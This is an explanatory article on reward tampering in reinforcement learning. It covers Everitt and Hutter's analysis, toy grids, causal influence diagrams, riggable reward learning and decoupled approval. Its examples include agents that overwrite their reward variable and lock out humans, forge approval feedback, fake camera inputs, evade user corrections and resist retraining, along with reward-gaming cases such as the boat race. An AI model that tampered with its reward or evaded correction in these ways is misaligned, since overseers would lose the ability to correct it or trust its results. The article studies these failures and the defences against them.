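# Reward tampering: when AI agents gain by manipulating their own reward process

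## What is reward tampering, and when does an agent gain by it?

Reward tampering is when a reinforcement learning agent raises its reward by changing the process that produces the reward, instead of by doing the task. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives numbers, called rewards, and training pushes it towards behaviour that earns a higher total. Designers try to set the rewards so that doing the intended task earns the most. But the rewards usually come from a program on a nearby computer, often with a person supplying judgements, and an agent that can reach this process may earn more by altering it than by doing the task.

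*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) sets out the problem formally. Everitt and Hutter, who both worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and the Australian National University, revised the paper with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published the new version in 2021. Designers can isolate or encrypt a reward program, but Everitt and Hutter do not expect such defences to hold as agents grow more capable. They therefore ask whether an agent that could tamper with its reward process would gain anything by doing so.

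### Observed and intended reward

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an episode. In chess, the states are board positions, and the reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

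In this model R is a piece of mathematics, and nothing the agent does can touch it. No chess move alters the rule that a win is worth 1. A working system is different, because there a physical process has to compute the reward, and that process has parts:

- the implemented reward function, meaning the actual program or trained model that turns information about the world into a number;
- the observations that this program takes as its input, such as camera images;
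- in many systems, human feedback that trains the program or updates it while the agent is running.

Each part of the reward process can diverge from what the designers meant, so observed reward can differ from intended reward. Observed reward is what the agent receives, and intended reward is what it would receive if the process measured the task as its designers meant. Training acts only on the observed reward.

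Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built the same gap into small test environments, each a grid of at most ten squares by ten. Every environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a "performance function", which scores what the designers wanted and which the agent never sees. Leike and colleagues concede that judging the agent by a hidden standard can seem unfair, but reply that real designers often have a standard in mind that they have failed to write down.

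### The types of tampering

Everitt and Hutter sorted reward tampering by the part of the process that the agent attacks. Their August 2019 version had three types.

In reward function tampering, an agent changes the implemented reward function. One example is an imaginary automated system administrator that, while inspecting a suspicious process, finds a variable in memory that tracks its own reward almost perfectly. It overwrites the variable, then encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower the number. Something similar is possible in the video game Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent that learned those moves could set its own score.

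In feedback tampering, an agent manipulates the human judgements used to train its reward function. In another hypothetical case, a city puts an AI in charge of its budget and utilities, and the AI learns residents' preferences through a web form. The AI discovers that it can submit the form itself any number of times, and soon uses it to approve all its own decisions.

The remaining type, reward-input tampering, falsifies the inputs to the reward function without changing the function itself or the feedback. For example, a robot might glue a picture in front of its camera so that the reward function registers a finished task.

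The 2021 version has only two types, because it counts feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering. This makes sense when feedback updates the reward function during the agent's life, since the agent can then change the function by corrupting the feedback as well as by editing the code. The separate name is still useful because the practical defences differ. Locking the file that contains the reward function doesn't prevent the agent from flattering or misleading the user who gives feedback.

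### Gaming, hacking and wireheading

"Reward hacking" means getting reward in ways the designers did not intend. It includes reward tampering and also reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward process without changing it.

The boat race of Leike and colleagues is a pure case of gaming, because the reward program works exactly as written throughout. A boat is supposed to sail clockwise round a small track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The reward function does not count laps. The boat can therefore shuttle back and forth over one arrow tile and collect as much reward as it would by racing, while its performance, measured as the net number of turns round the track, stays at zero.

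In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the same track. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, which they count as reward hacking. That description is doubtful, because GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 in the observed reward it was supposedly exploiting, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed the laps, averaged 24.07. The prompts also left out the aim of the game and its reward rules. When the experimenters told a different Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Some of the behavior they saw was probably confusion rather than reward hacking.

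Some older papers classify reward tampering under other names. In another of the 2017 environments, an agent waters tomato plants and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. If it stands on a square that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered, so its observed reward is at the maximum while the plants dry out. Leike and colleagues classify this as "a slightly different form" of reward gaming. In later terminology, it is reward-input tampering, and it is a small version of the "delusion box" that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau named in 2011.

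The term "wireheading" comes from experiments on brains, and writers on AI mostly use it for an agent that interferes with the physical implementation of its reward signal. Reward tampering covers both a program that overwrites its reward variable and one that persuades its user to give generous feedback, while "wireheading" fits the first better than the second.

The brain experiments are the closest thing to a real precedent. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for an electric current delivered directly to the brain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, recounts that the discovery was an accident. Olds had aimed an electrode at a region that controls sleep and, in one rat, missed. That rat kept returning to the corner of its box where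 it had received the current. Olds then starved it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms and the current available halfway along the right arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food. The first rat given a lever that switched on the current pressed it about once every five seconds. Rats with electrodes in certain parts of the hypothalamus later reached 2,000 presses an hour.

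Eating normally produces the rewarding signal, but here the rats got the signal without eating. Everitt and Hutter list the case as an example of reward function tampering. It closely resembles tampering in one way, because an animal that learns from reward dropped a useful activity as soon as it had a shorter route to the reward. But Olds, not the rats, created that route by implanting the electrode and wiring up the lever. The effect was also not quite as total as Everitt and Hutter suggest when they say the rats forgot to eat and sleep. When Olds turned off the current, the first lever-pressing rat tried about seven more times and went to sleep.

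### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter work through their analysis on a toy problem. An agent moves about a grid that holds one diamond and three rocks, and it can push them into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward at each time step is

intended reward = (diamonds in goal area) − (rocks in goal area).

The program that computes the observed reward has two adjustable parameters, d for diamonds and r for rocks:

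observed reward = d × (diamonds in goal area) + r × (rocks in goal area).

The two formulas agree when d = +1 and r = −1. But each parameter has its own square in the grid, just as it would have a place in a real computer's memory. When the agent steps on one of these squares, that parameter flips between +1 and −1.

| In the goal area | d | r | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
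|---|---|---|---|---|
| one diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| one diamond, one rock | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| one diamond, one rock | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

A standard agent, in Everitt and Hutter's sense, predicts the rewards it would receive under each available policy and picks the policy with the largest predicted sum. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent has the diamond in place after step 10. If it then stands still, it receives 1 per step for the remaining 90 steps, so the observed and intended totals are both 90. If it instead spends the next 20 steps walking to the rock switch and then pushing a rock into the goal area, it receives 1 per step during the detour and 2 per step for the last 70 steps. The observed total is then 160, but the intended total is only 20. A standard agent takes the detour because it correctly predicts that doing so yields the larger observed total.

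The agent has to know about the switch. An agent that learns purely from experience might never step on it and so would have no reason to go there. But Everitt and Hutter point out that a few accidental visits could be enough, because an agent that learns to predict its rewards accurately will learn that flipping the switch raises them.

In the 2021 version of the example, the program starts with the wrong value, r = +1, and a user corrects it. This is closer to practice, where designers expect to find and fix mistakes in a reward function. It also shows how similar gaming and tampering can be. An agent that delivers rocks before the correction is gaming, because it exploits an error it did not make. The user then sets r to −1, and the diamond and rock that were earning 2 per step now earn 0. If the agent walks over and sets r back to +1, it is tampering, even though the grid looks the same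 as it did before the correction. The agent would earn even more by preventing the correction.

The user and the agent both change r, and the two changes are physically the same, so an observer who saw only the grid and its switches could not tell which flips were tampering. The difference is that the designers intended only the user to have this power. The 2021 version therefore defines reward function tampering by reference to conditions that the designers intend the reward function to meet.

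The intended conditions are easy to state in the toy grid but may not be elsewhere. Leike and colleagues ask how their tomato agent should know that the bucket is a cheat, when a sprinkler that watered every plant automatically would be an ingenious solution. Everitt and Hutter give an example, marked "possibly real", of a social network that optimises for users' reactions and gradually shifts their tastes towards whatever it serves. Whether that is feedback tampering depends on what the company intended those reactions to measure, which it may never have decided.

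### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams to find out which agents gain by tampering, so that they don't have to work through every grid by hand. These diagrams are graphs of what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards whose sum it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows the node's value when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

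Take the grid over its first few time steps. Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the positions of the agent, rocks and diamond at the next step, Θ₂ the pair of parameters (d, r) at that step, and R₂ the observed reward. The action can move objects, so there is an arrow from A₁ to S₂. It can also flip a switch, so there is an arrow from A₁ to Θ₂. The reward depends on both. Two routes therefore lead from the action to the reward:

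- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the route the designers had in mind;
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, the tampering route.

Since a flipped switch stays flipped, the second route also continues through the next step's parameters, Θ₃, to the next reward, R₃, and so on to the end of the episode. The user's corrections enter through another node, which represents the intended reward function and has an arrow into the parameters. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to that node, because the agent cannot change what the designers intended. But those intentions affect the observed reward only through the parameters, which the agent can change.

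In such a diagram, influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal, a means to more reward, only if a directed path runs from one of the agent's decisions through X to a reward. Otherwise the agent either can't influence X or gains no reward by doing so. The parameters of a standard agent's reward function lie on such a path, and Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent may have an incentive to tamper with that function.

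Paths that pass through one of the agent's own later decisions are a separate case. Suppose the agent can use its first move to look around the grid, and what it sees affects its reward only by guiding its second move. The agent then gains by making the observation more accurate but not by faking it, since a false picture would only lead to a worse choice. The 2019 version calls this an incentive for better information and does not count it as an incentive to tamper.

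Everitt and Hutter write "may" in their conclusion because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another, not how much or in which direction. If a diagram has no path through X, that proves the agent can't gain by influencing X, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, whether the agent gains depends on the numbers. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering, though the path is still there. The agent in the grid also gains nothing if the episode ends at step 30 instead of step 100, even though the diagram has the same kinds of arrow for both lengths. It would finish its 20-step detour just as the rewards stopped, having collected exactly what it would have earned by standing still.

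So a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. The proof also depends on the diagram being accurate, because each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. The diagram for the grid, for instance, assumes that the parameters do not themselves move rocks or diamonds, which is true there but at best roughly true of a real machine. Everitt and Hutter offer incentives as a guide to what agents do as they become more capable, but grant that an actual agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its data and the random numbers it started from.

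The one-sidedness is convenient for designers, though, because they want to show that an incentive is absent. They can do this by changing the agent until no path in the diagram runs from its actions through the reward parameters to whatever it maximises. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Daniel Dewey had attempted roughly this in agent designs published years before anyone drew the diagram.

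## Can an agent be designed to leave its reward function alone?

Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite will improve its expected results. A machine that simply added up future rewards could prove that its best rewrite was a reward function that always returns the maximum. Everitt and Hutter think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering. They also credit Schmidhuber with the basic remedy, which is for the agent to score every future it simulates with its current reward function, even futures in which it would have a different one.

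In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that an agent built to maximize its rewards has no other goal, and expected very capable ones to work at cross-purposes to people. Dewey proposed instead an agent that maximizes a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that it does not know at the start. The designers specify only what counts as evidence about that function. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that an advanced reinforcement learner can work against all sorts of attempts to keep it from wireheading, but that this problem disappears with an agent of Dewey's kind.

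### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Everitt and Hutter call the general idea current-reward-function optimization. Let Θₖ be the reward parameters at time k, which in the rocks-and-diamonds grid are the pair (d, r), and let m be the last step. At time k, a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

The modified agent maximizes

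R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The agent sums R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Θₖ is already fixed when the agent acts at time k, so the agent cannot raise the total by changing the reward parameters.

In the 100-step episode from the previous section, a detour to the rock switch after step 10 raised the observed total from 90, for standing still, to 160. But under the reward parameters in place at step 10, a rock reduces the reward by 1. Scored with those parameters, the detour earns 1 per step for 20 steps and 1 − 1 = 0 per step for the other 70, for a total of 20. This is less than the 90 for standing still, so the agent stands still.

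To make this calculation, the agent must be able to apply its current reward function to states it has only imagined. This is usually feasible when the function is a computer program. Many systems that plan ahead instead use a learned predictor of reward, which Everitt and Hutter warn is easy to confuse with the reward function itself. An agent that plans with such a predictor can still learn to tamper after accidentally stepping on the switch a few times.

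The method also does not fix a reward function that was wrong from the start. If r is +1 by mistake, the agent gathers rocks until someone corrects r. How the agent responds to the correction depends on a further design choice.

### When the goal is about to change

The agent chooses each action to optimise the reward function in force at that time. If the function changes halfway through an episode, the agent may spend the first half pushing rocks into the goal area and the second half pushing them out again. This behaviour is called time-inconsistent. Everitt and Hutter describe two agents that handle time inconsistency differently.

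A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) expects its later actions to serve whatever reward function it has by then, and plans accordingly. It works backwards from the final step, calculating what it would do there under each possible setting of the reward function's parameters, then repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the present. A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if all its later actions would serve its current reward function.

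In the 2021 grid, where r starts at the wrong value and a user tries to correct it, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct r and then gathers diamonds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that by step 20 the diamond and all three rocks are in the goal area and the user is about to set r to −1. Under the current reward function, the four objects are worth 4 per step, or 320 over the remaining 80 steps. The TI-considering agent predicts that after a correction it would push the rocks out, leaving a diamond worth about 80. Avoiding the user is therefore worth about 240 to it, although keeping all four objects in the goal area is worth 80 × (1 − 3) = −160 under the intended reward function. The TI-ignoring agent predicts 320 whether or not the user reaches the switch, so it has no reason to avoid the user.

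In a causal influence diagram, the TI-considering agent's motive to influence its later reward function Θ₂ follows the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The current function Θ₁ determines R₃, so changing Θ₂ no longer affects how the agent scores the future, but it still affects the agent's next action, A₂. The TI-ignoring agent plans with a diagram in which Θ₂ does not affect A₂. In reality it does, so this design relies on a false belief about the agent's own future to produce good behaviour.

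*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) had already analysed these agents mathematically under other names. Its example is a chess program that enters its moves as text and discovers a bug where entering a certain string replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program enters that string depends on how it evaluates the future.

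| Agent | Name in 2016 | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to serve | Attitude to changing its goal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | hedonistic | the future function | either | seeks an easier goal | cares only about survival |
| TI-considering | realistic | the present function | the future function | avoids it | resists correction |
| TI-ignoring | ignorant | the present function | the present function | indifferent | damages itself by accident |

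The standard agent enters the string. The TI-considering agent doesn't, because a successor that scores every position as perfect would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues proved that any self-modification such an agent makes on its optimal path is harmless according to its original utility function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, a much weaker guarantee that also holds for TI-ignoring agents. Neither result covers a program that hacks the chessboard so that it appears to have won.

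The TI-considering agent's stronger guarantee is a problem for designers who have made a mistake, because the agent protects its reward function from them as well as from accidents and hostile outsiders. Everitt and colleagues add that if the reward function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent has reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also switch off its own exploration, since trying things out usually reduces reward in the short run.

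The TI-ignoring agent has the opposite fault. If the shortest route to a diamond crosses a parameter square, the agent takes it, even though it may afterwards work to keep diamonds out. It won't repair a broken channel for the user's corrections. Everitt and Hutter also imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. The agent can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function once they have them. It starts the process anyway, because its current function counts diamonds without limit. A designer can add penalties for stepping on parameter squares or starting such processes, but safety then depends again on writing a good reward function, which was the original problem.

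The training algorithm may also affect which kind of agent a designer gets. Everitt and Hutter suggest that SARSA, which learns from the action the agent takes next, may naturally produce TI-considering behaviour, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may naturally produce TI-ignoring behaviour.

### Three assumptions

The proof that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to tamper makes three assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, meaning that nothing in the world responds to it except through the agent's actions. It must be state-based, so that it scores rocks and diamonds and not the settings of its parameters. It must also be uninformative, meaning that its parameters give the agent no useful information about the rest of the world.

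Privacy is probably the hardest assumption to guarantee outside a grid. Suppose a second program can read the agent's code and will trade diamonds only with agents whose reward function makes cheating unprofitable. The agent can then get more diamonds, judged by its current reward function, by rewriting that function to satisfy the trading partner. Everitt and Hutter point to open-source game theory, the study of games between programs that can read one another's code, for such cases. The other two assumptions can also fail. A reward function that paid a bonus for r = +1 would give the agent a direct reason to flip the switch. An agent with a poor memory might flip it as a note to itself.

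### Steering what one learns

Many systems learn their reward function from human feedback while they are acting, so the function is supposed to keep changing. A TI-considering agent is unsuitable here. Everitt and Hutter imagine a grid in which an expert, who knows what the user wants, and a fool, who approves of everything, both chase the agent to give it feedback. A TI-considering agent runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it adopts the expert's view and from then on flees only the fool, but if the fool catches it first, it flees only the expert. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't flee and learns from whichever it happens to meet, which works only if good feedback is much more likely than bad.

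Dewey's value learners have no reason to overwrite their utility function, but Demski and Garrabrant note that such an agent might give people a drug that changed what they wanted, if that made its job easier. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had earlier studied when an agent gains by influencing the values it is supposed to be learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) then formalized the problem.

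They define a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history of actions and observations and returns probabilities for the possible reward functions. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected final reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. Suppose the child already knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor. The process is then riggable, because the child's choice of parent determines which reward function it expects to get. A child that maximizes reward asks its mother, although it learns nothing from her answer.

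The child will even accept a loss to influence which career it is told to pursue. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking her is worse under both reward functions, because a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process can produce such a loss under a suitable relabeling of the reward functions, and that no unriggable process can.

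A stricter property is uninfluenceability. In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history matters only as evidence of those facts. In symbols, with h for the history and μ for a possible environment,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

For instance, if the two parents always agree, the child's process has this form, because either answer only reveals which kind of family the child lives in.

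Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can't plan to shift them, on average, in a chosen direction. But some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, each parent would answer banker or doctor, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. The child can't rig the outcome, because each career is equally likely whichever parent it asks. But in a family where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's goal depends on whom it asks, so facts about the family alone don't determine it.

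A chess example shows why this gap matters. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals but not the sides, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does better by swapping, because losing is much easier than winning.

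Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function and therefore the same best behaviour. This applies to the chess agent too, so an uninfluenceable process can still lead to bad behaviour. The agent might believe that the coin would land one way if it swapped the goals and the other way if it didn't. Under that belief, a fixed fact about the coin determines the agent's goal, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the best plan is still to swap the goals and lose. Uninfluenceability therefore protects the user only to the extent that the agent's model of the world is correct.

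The 2020 experiments used Q-learning on a small grid with a mother, a father, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent gave each career half the weight. When both parents would have said doctor, the standard agent learned to ask neither and go directly to the money. It earned ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under its own weighting, but −0.1 under the doctor reward function. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, it asked the father, who was nearer, and its expected reward was 5.2. Scored by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, while an agent designed to follow what the mother would say averaged 5.0. This last comparison somewhat favors the second agent, because the experimenters had stipulated that the mother was right.

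### Direct learning and counterfactual rewards

Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to build an agent that has no incentive to corrupt its feedback. In what the 2021 version calls direct learning, the reward depends on the user's true parameters, Θ*, which the agent never observes. Feedback D is only evidence about them, and the agent weighs it by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ* | D, S) ∝ P(D | S, Θ*) × P(Θ*).

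The term P(D | S, Θ*) is the likelihood: how probable this feedback would be, in this situation, if the user wanted Θ*.

In a simplified version of the grid with the expert and the fool, the user wants diamonds, the expert has already told the agent so, and the agent has two actions left. Picking up a rock always works, while a search for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so two searches earn 0.5 on average. The agent could instead ask the fool, who always answers "rock", and then pick up a rock. A standard agent that trusts the latest feedback values this plan at 1. The direct learner values it at 0, because the fool would have given the same answer whatever the user wanted, so the answer doesn't change the agent's estimate of Θ*.

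The direct learner gets this right because its designers wrote a likelihood that treats the fool's answers as unreliable. The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience because it never observes Θ* and so can't check its guesses. If the designers gave the fool and the expert equal credibility, the agent might consult both and average their answers. Even if the agent reasoned perfectly, a bad likelihood could make it confident in the wrong goal. It might then discount or ignore the user's later corrections, since it would treat them as just more evidence.

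The other construction gives the agent a counterfactual reward function, learned from the feedback the user would have given if the agent had behaved differently. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it inside. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward function that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, forging one is useless, because the forgery gives it no information about what that function would have been.

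In Everitt and Hutter's version, the designers choose a safe policy, perhaps one trained to modest competence in a closed simulation. The agent uses its actual observations to predict the feedback that the safe policy would have received. An ordinary reward model turns this predicted feedback into a reward function, which the agent uses to score its real actions. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where only the expert can reach it. However often the agent visits the fool, it still uses the expert's answer, so asking the fool for permission to collect rocks is again worth 0.

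With this approach, the reward model doesn't have to recognise corrupted feedback, though the agent still needs a sound likelihood to predict what the user would have said. The approach also weakens corrections to surprising behaviour, which are the ones a user would most want to count. Suppose the agent does something the safe policy would never have done, and the alarmed user changes the reward function. Under the safe policy, the user would have left the function alone, so the agent can ignore the update except for what it reveals about the user's wishes in general.

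Both agents also gain from knowing more about what the user wants. This is mostly welcome, since it gives them a reason to keep the user's feedback accurate and to keep receiving it. But an agent could also seek this information by reading private messages or questioning someone who would rather be left alone, unless the reward function it has learned already penalizes doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". For direct learning, Everitt and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the likelihood stays open to revision and the agent is TI-ignoring about that one component. The agent would then have no reason to stop its designers from repairing a bad likelihood,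 but also no reason to protect a good one.

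## What if the observations or human feedback behind the reward can be corrupted?

An agent can feed false information to its reward function without changing the function itself. The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which gives an agent control over everything that it and its reward function observe. Using the current reward function to evaluate future outcomes does not solve this problem, because that function would also give full reward for fake observations.

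Everitt and Hutter add a version of the box to their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent now sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to the camera lens. An agent that collects four fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area gets the highest possible observed reward without moving any real diamonds.

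Ring and Orseau noticed that such an agent is partly restrained if it shares a camera with its reward function, because covering the lens also deprives the agent of information it may need. With separate cameras, the agent can give the reward function false input and still see where it is going.

### Rewarding beliefs

Hibbard proposed giving the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw observation. An agent that plans ahead keeps these beliefs in a belief state, an internal summary of what it has seen and done that it uses to predict what it will see next.

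In the grid, an agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can take this into account. It can also clear the lens later and see the real diamonds again, so it has to keep track of where they are to predict what it will see. The agent therefore gains no reward from the picture, because the picture doesn't change its beliefs about the diamonds.

This works only if the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent learns its beliefs by predicting observations, so it has no reason to represent a fact that never affects what it observes. The reward function must also be able to read the agent's belief state, which may be the internal state of a neural network. If the reward function interprets some belief states incorrectly, the agent can gain by getting itself into those states.

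Retraining the agent's predictor can also cause misreadings. One predictor might encode "90% sure the diamond is in the goal area" as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first predictor would then reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent, which plans for such changes, therefore has a reason to resist retraining, while a TI-ignoring agent does not.

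Everitt and Hutter also consider a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. But a designer who knew the right sequence of moves could program those moves directly.

### Two worlds that look the same

Belief-based reward relies on the agent getting some uncorrupted observations. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that every remedy needs some assumption of this kind. In their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which a corruption function C turns into the observed reward C(s, R(s)). They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in.

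Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s). The mirror world's corruption function undoes this change and then applies C, so the observed rewards are identical in both worlds. The agent can't tell the worlds apart and behaves the same way in both, so behavior that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other.

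Suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower, and it observes a reward of 1 per step for either. In one possible world, the shower has short-circuited its reward sensor, so baking is really worth 1 and showering 0. In a second, showering is worth 1 and the observed reward for baking is false. A robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 50 in both, which is half the maximum, and no policy has a better worst case.

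The general argument is the same. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals of true reward available in the original world over t steps, and let G be the total that some policy collects there. The policy's regret is M − G. In the mirror world the best total is t − m and the policy collects t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, the theorem follows from picking the world where this is largest.

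Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. It is useful because it makes designers state which kinds of corruption they are ruling out. They also proved that limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself, since an agent can still have nearly the maximum regret, even if it uses Bayes' rule to account for corruption.

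One remedy they recommend is decoupled reinforcement learning, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. The robot's sensor fails only in the shower, so a person could tell the robot in the kitchen that showering is worth nothing.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned this idea into a practical training method. It replaces rewards with approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is once its later consequences are taken into account. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. Training repeats the following steps:

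1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
3. It independently draws another action from the same policy. This is the query, which it does not carry out.
4. The supervisor scores the query. The action from step 2 may corrupt this score before the agent receives it.
5. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the score received.

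Ordinary approval training is the same except that the supervisor scores the action the agent actually took.

Suppose an agent can either work, which merits an approval of 1, or press a button, which merits 0. Pressing the button adds 5 to the next feedback that arrives.

| Action taken | Query | Approval merited | Approval received |
|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 1 | 1 |
| press | work | 1 | 6 |
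| work | press | 0 | 0 |
| press | press | 0 | 5 |

In ordinary training the action and the query always match, so work receives 1, pressing receives 5, and training favours pressing. With independent queries, all four rows occur. If the agent presses half the time, queries about work receive 3.5 on average and queries about pressing receive 2.5. If it presses with probability p, the averages are 1 + 5p and 5p, so the average for work is higher by 1 for any p.

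The bonus also drops out of the average training update. Write π(k) for the probability of query k, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. An average bonus of b on every query contributes

b × Σ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = b × ∇ Σ π(k) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A single lucky press can still reinforce the wrong query, but such errors cancel on average. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise the button as a form of tampering, only to see that pressing it is not useful work.

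This proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whatever the query is. If pressing the button instead adds 5 only to approval of pressing, queries about work receive 1 and queries about pressing receive 5p on average. Training then favours pressing once the agent presses more than a fifth of the time. An example would be an agent that persuaded its supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues think the proof's assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suggest that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough at first.

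### The test in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that DeepMind built to study tampering. In most simulators, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab instead stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. The program writes each new value by repositioning one block relative to the other. Moving the first block therefore corrupts only the next reading, while moving the reference block corrupts all later readings.

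Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large one was worth 10 and ended the episode. The large apple was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return in the table is the average true reward per episode.

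| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward, outside the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

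The agent with secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, the version described in the steps above, had the same rate.

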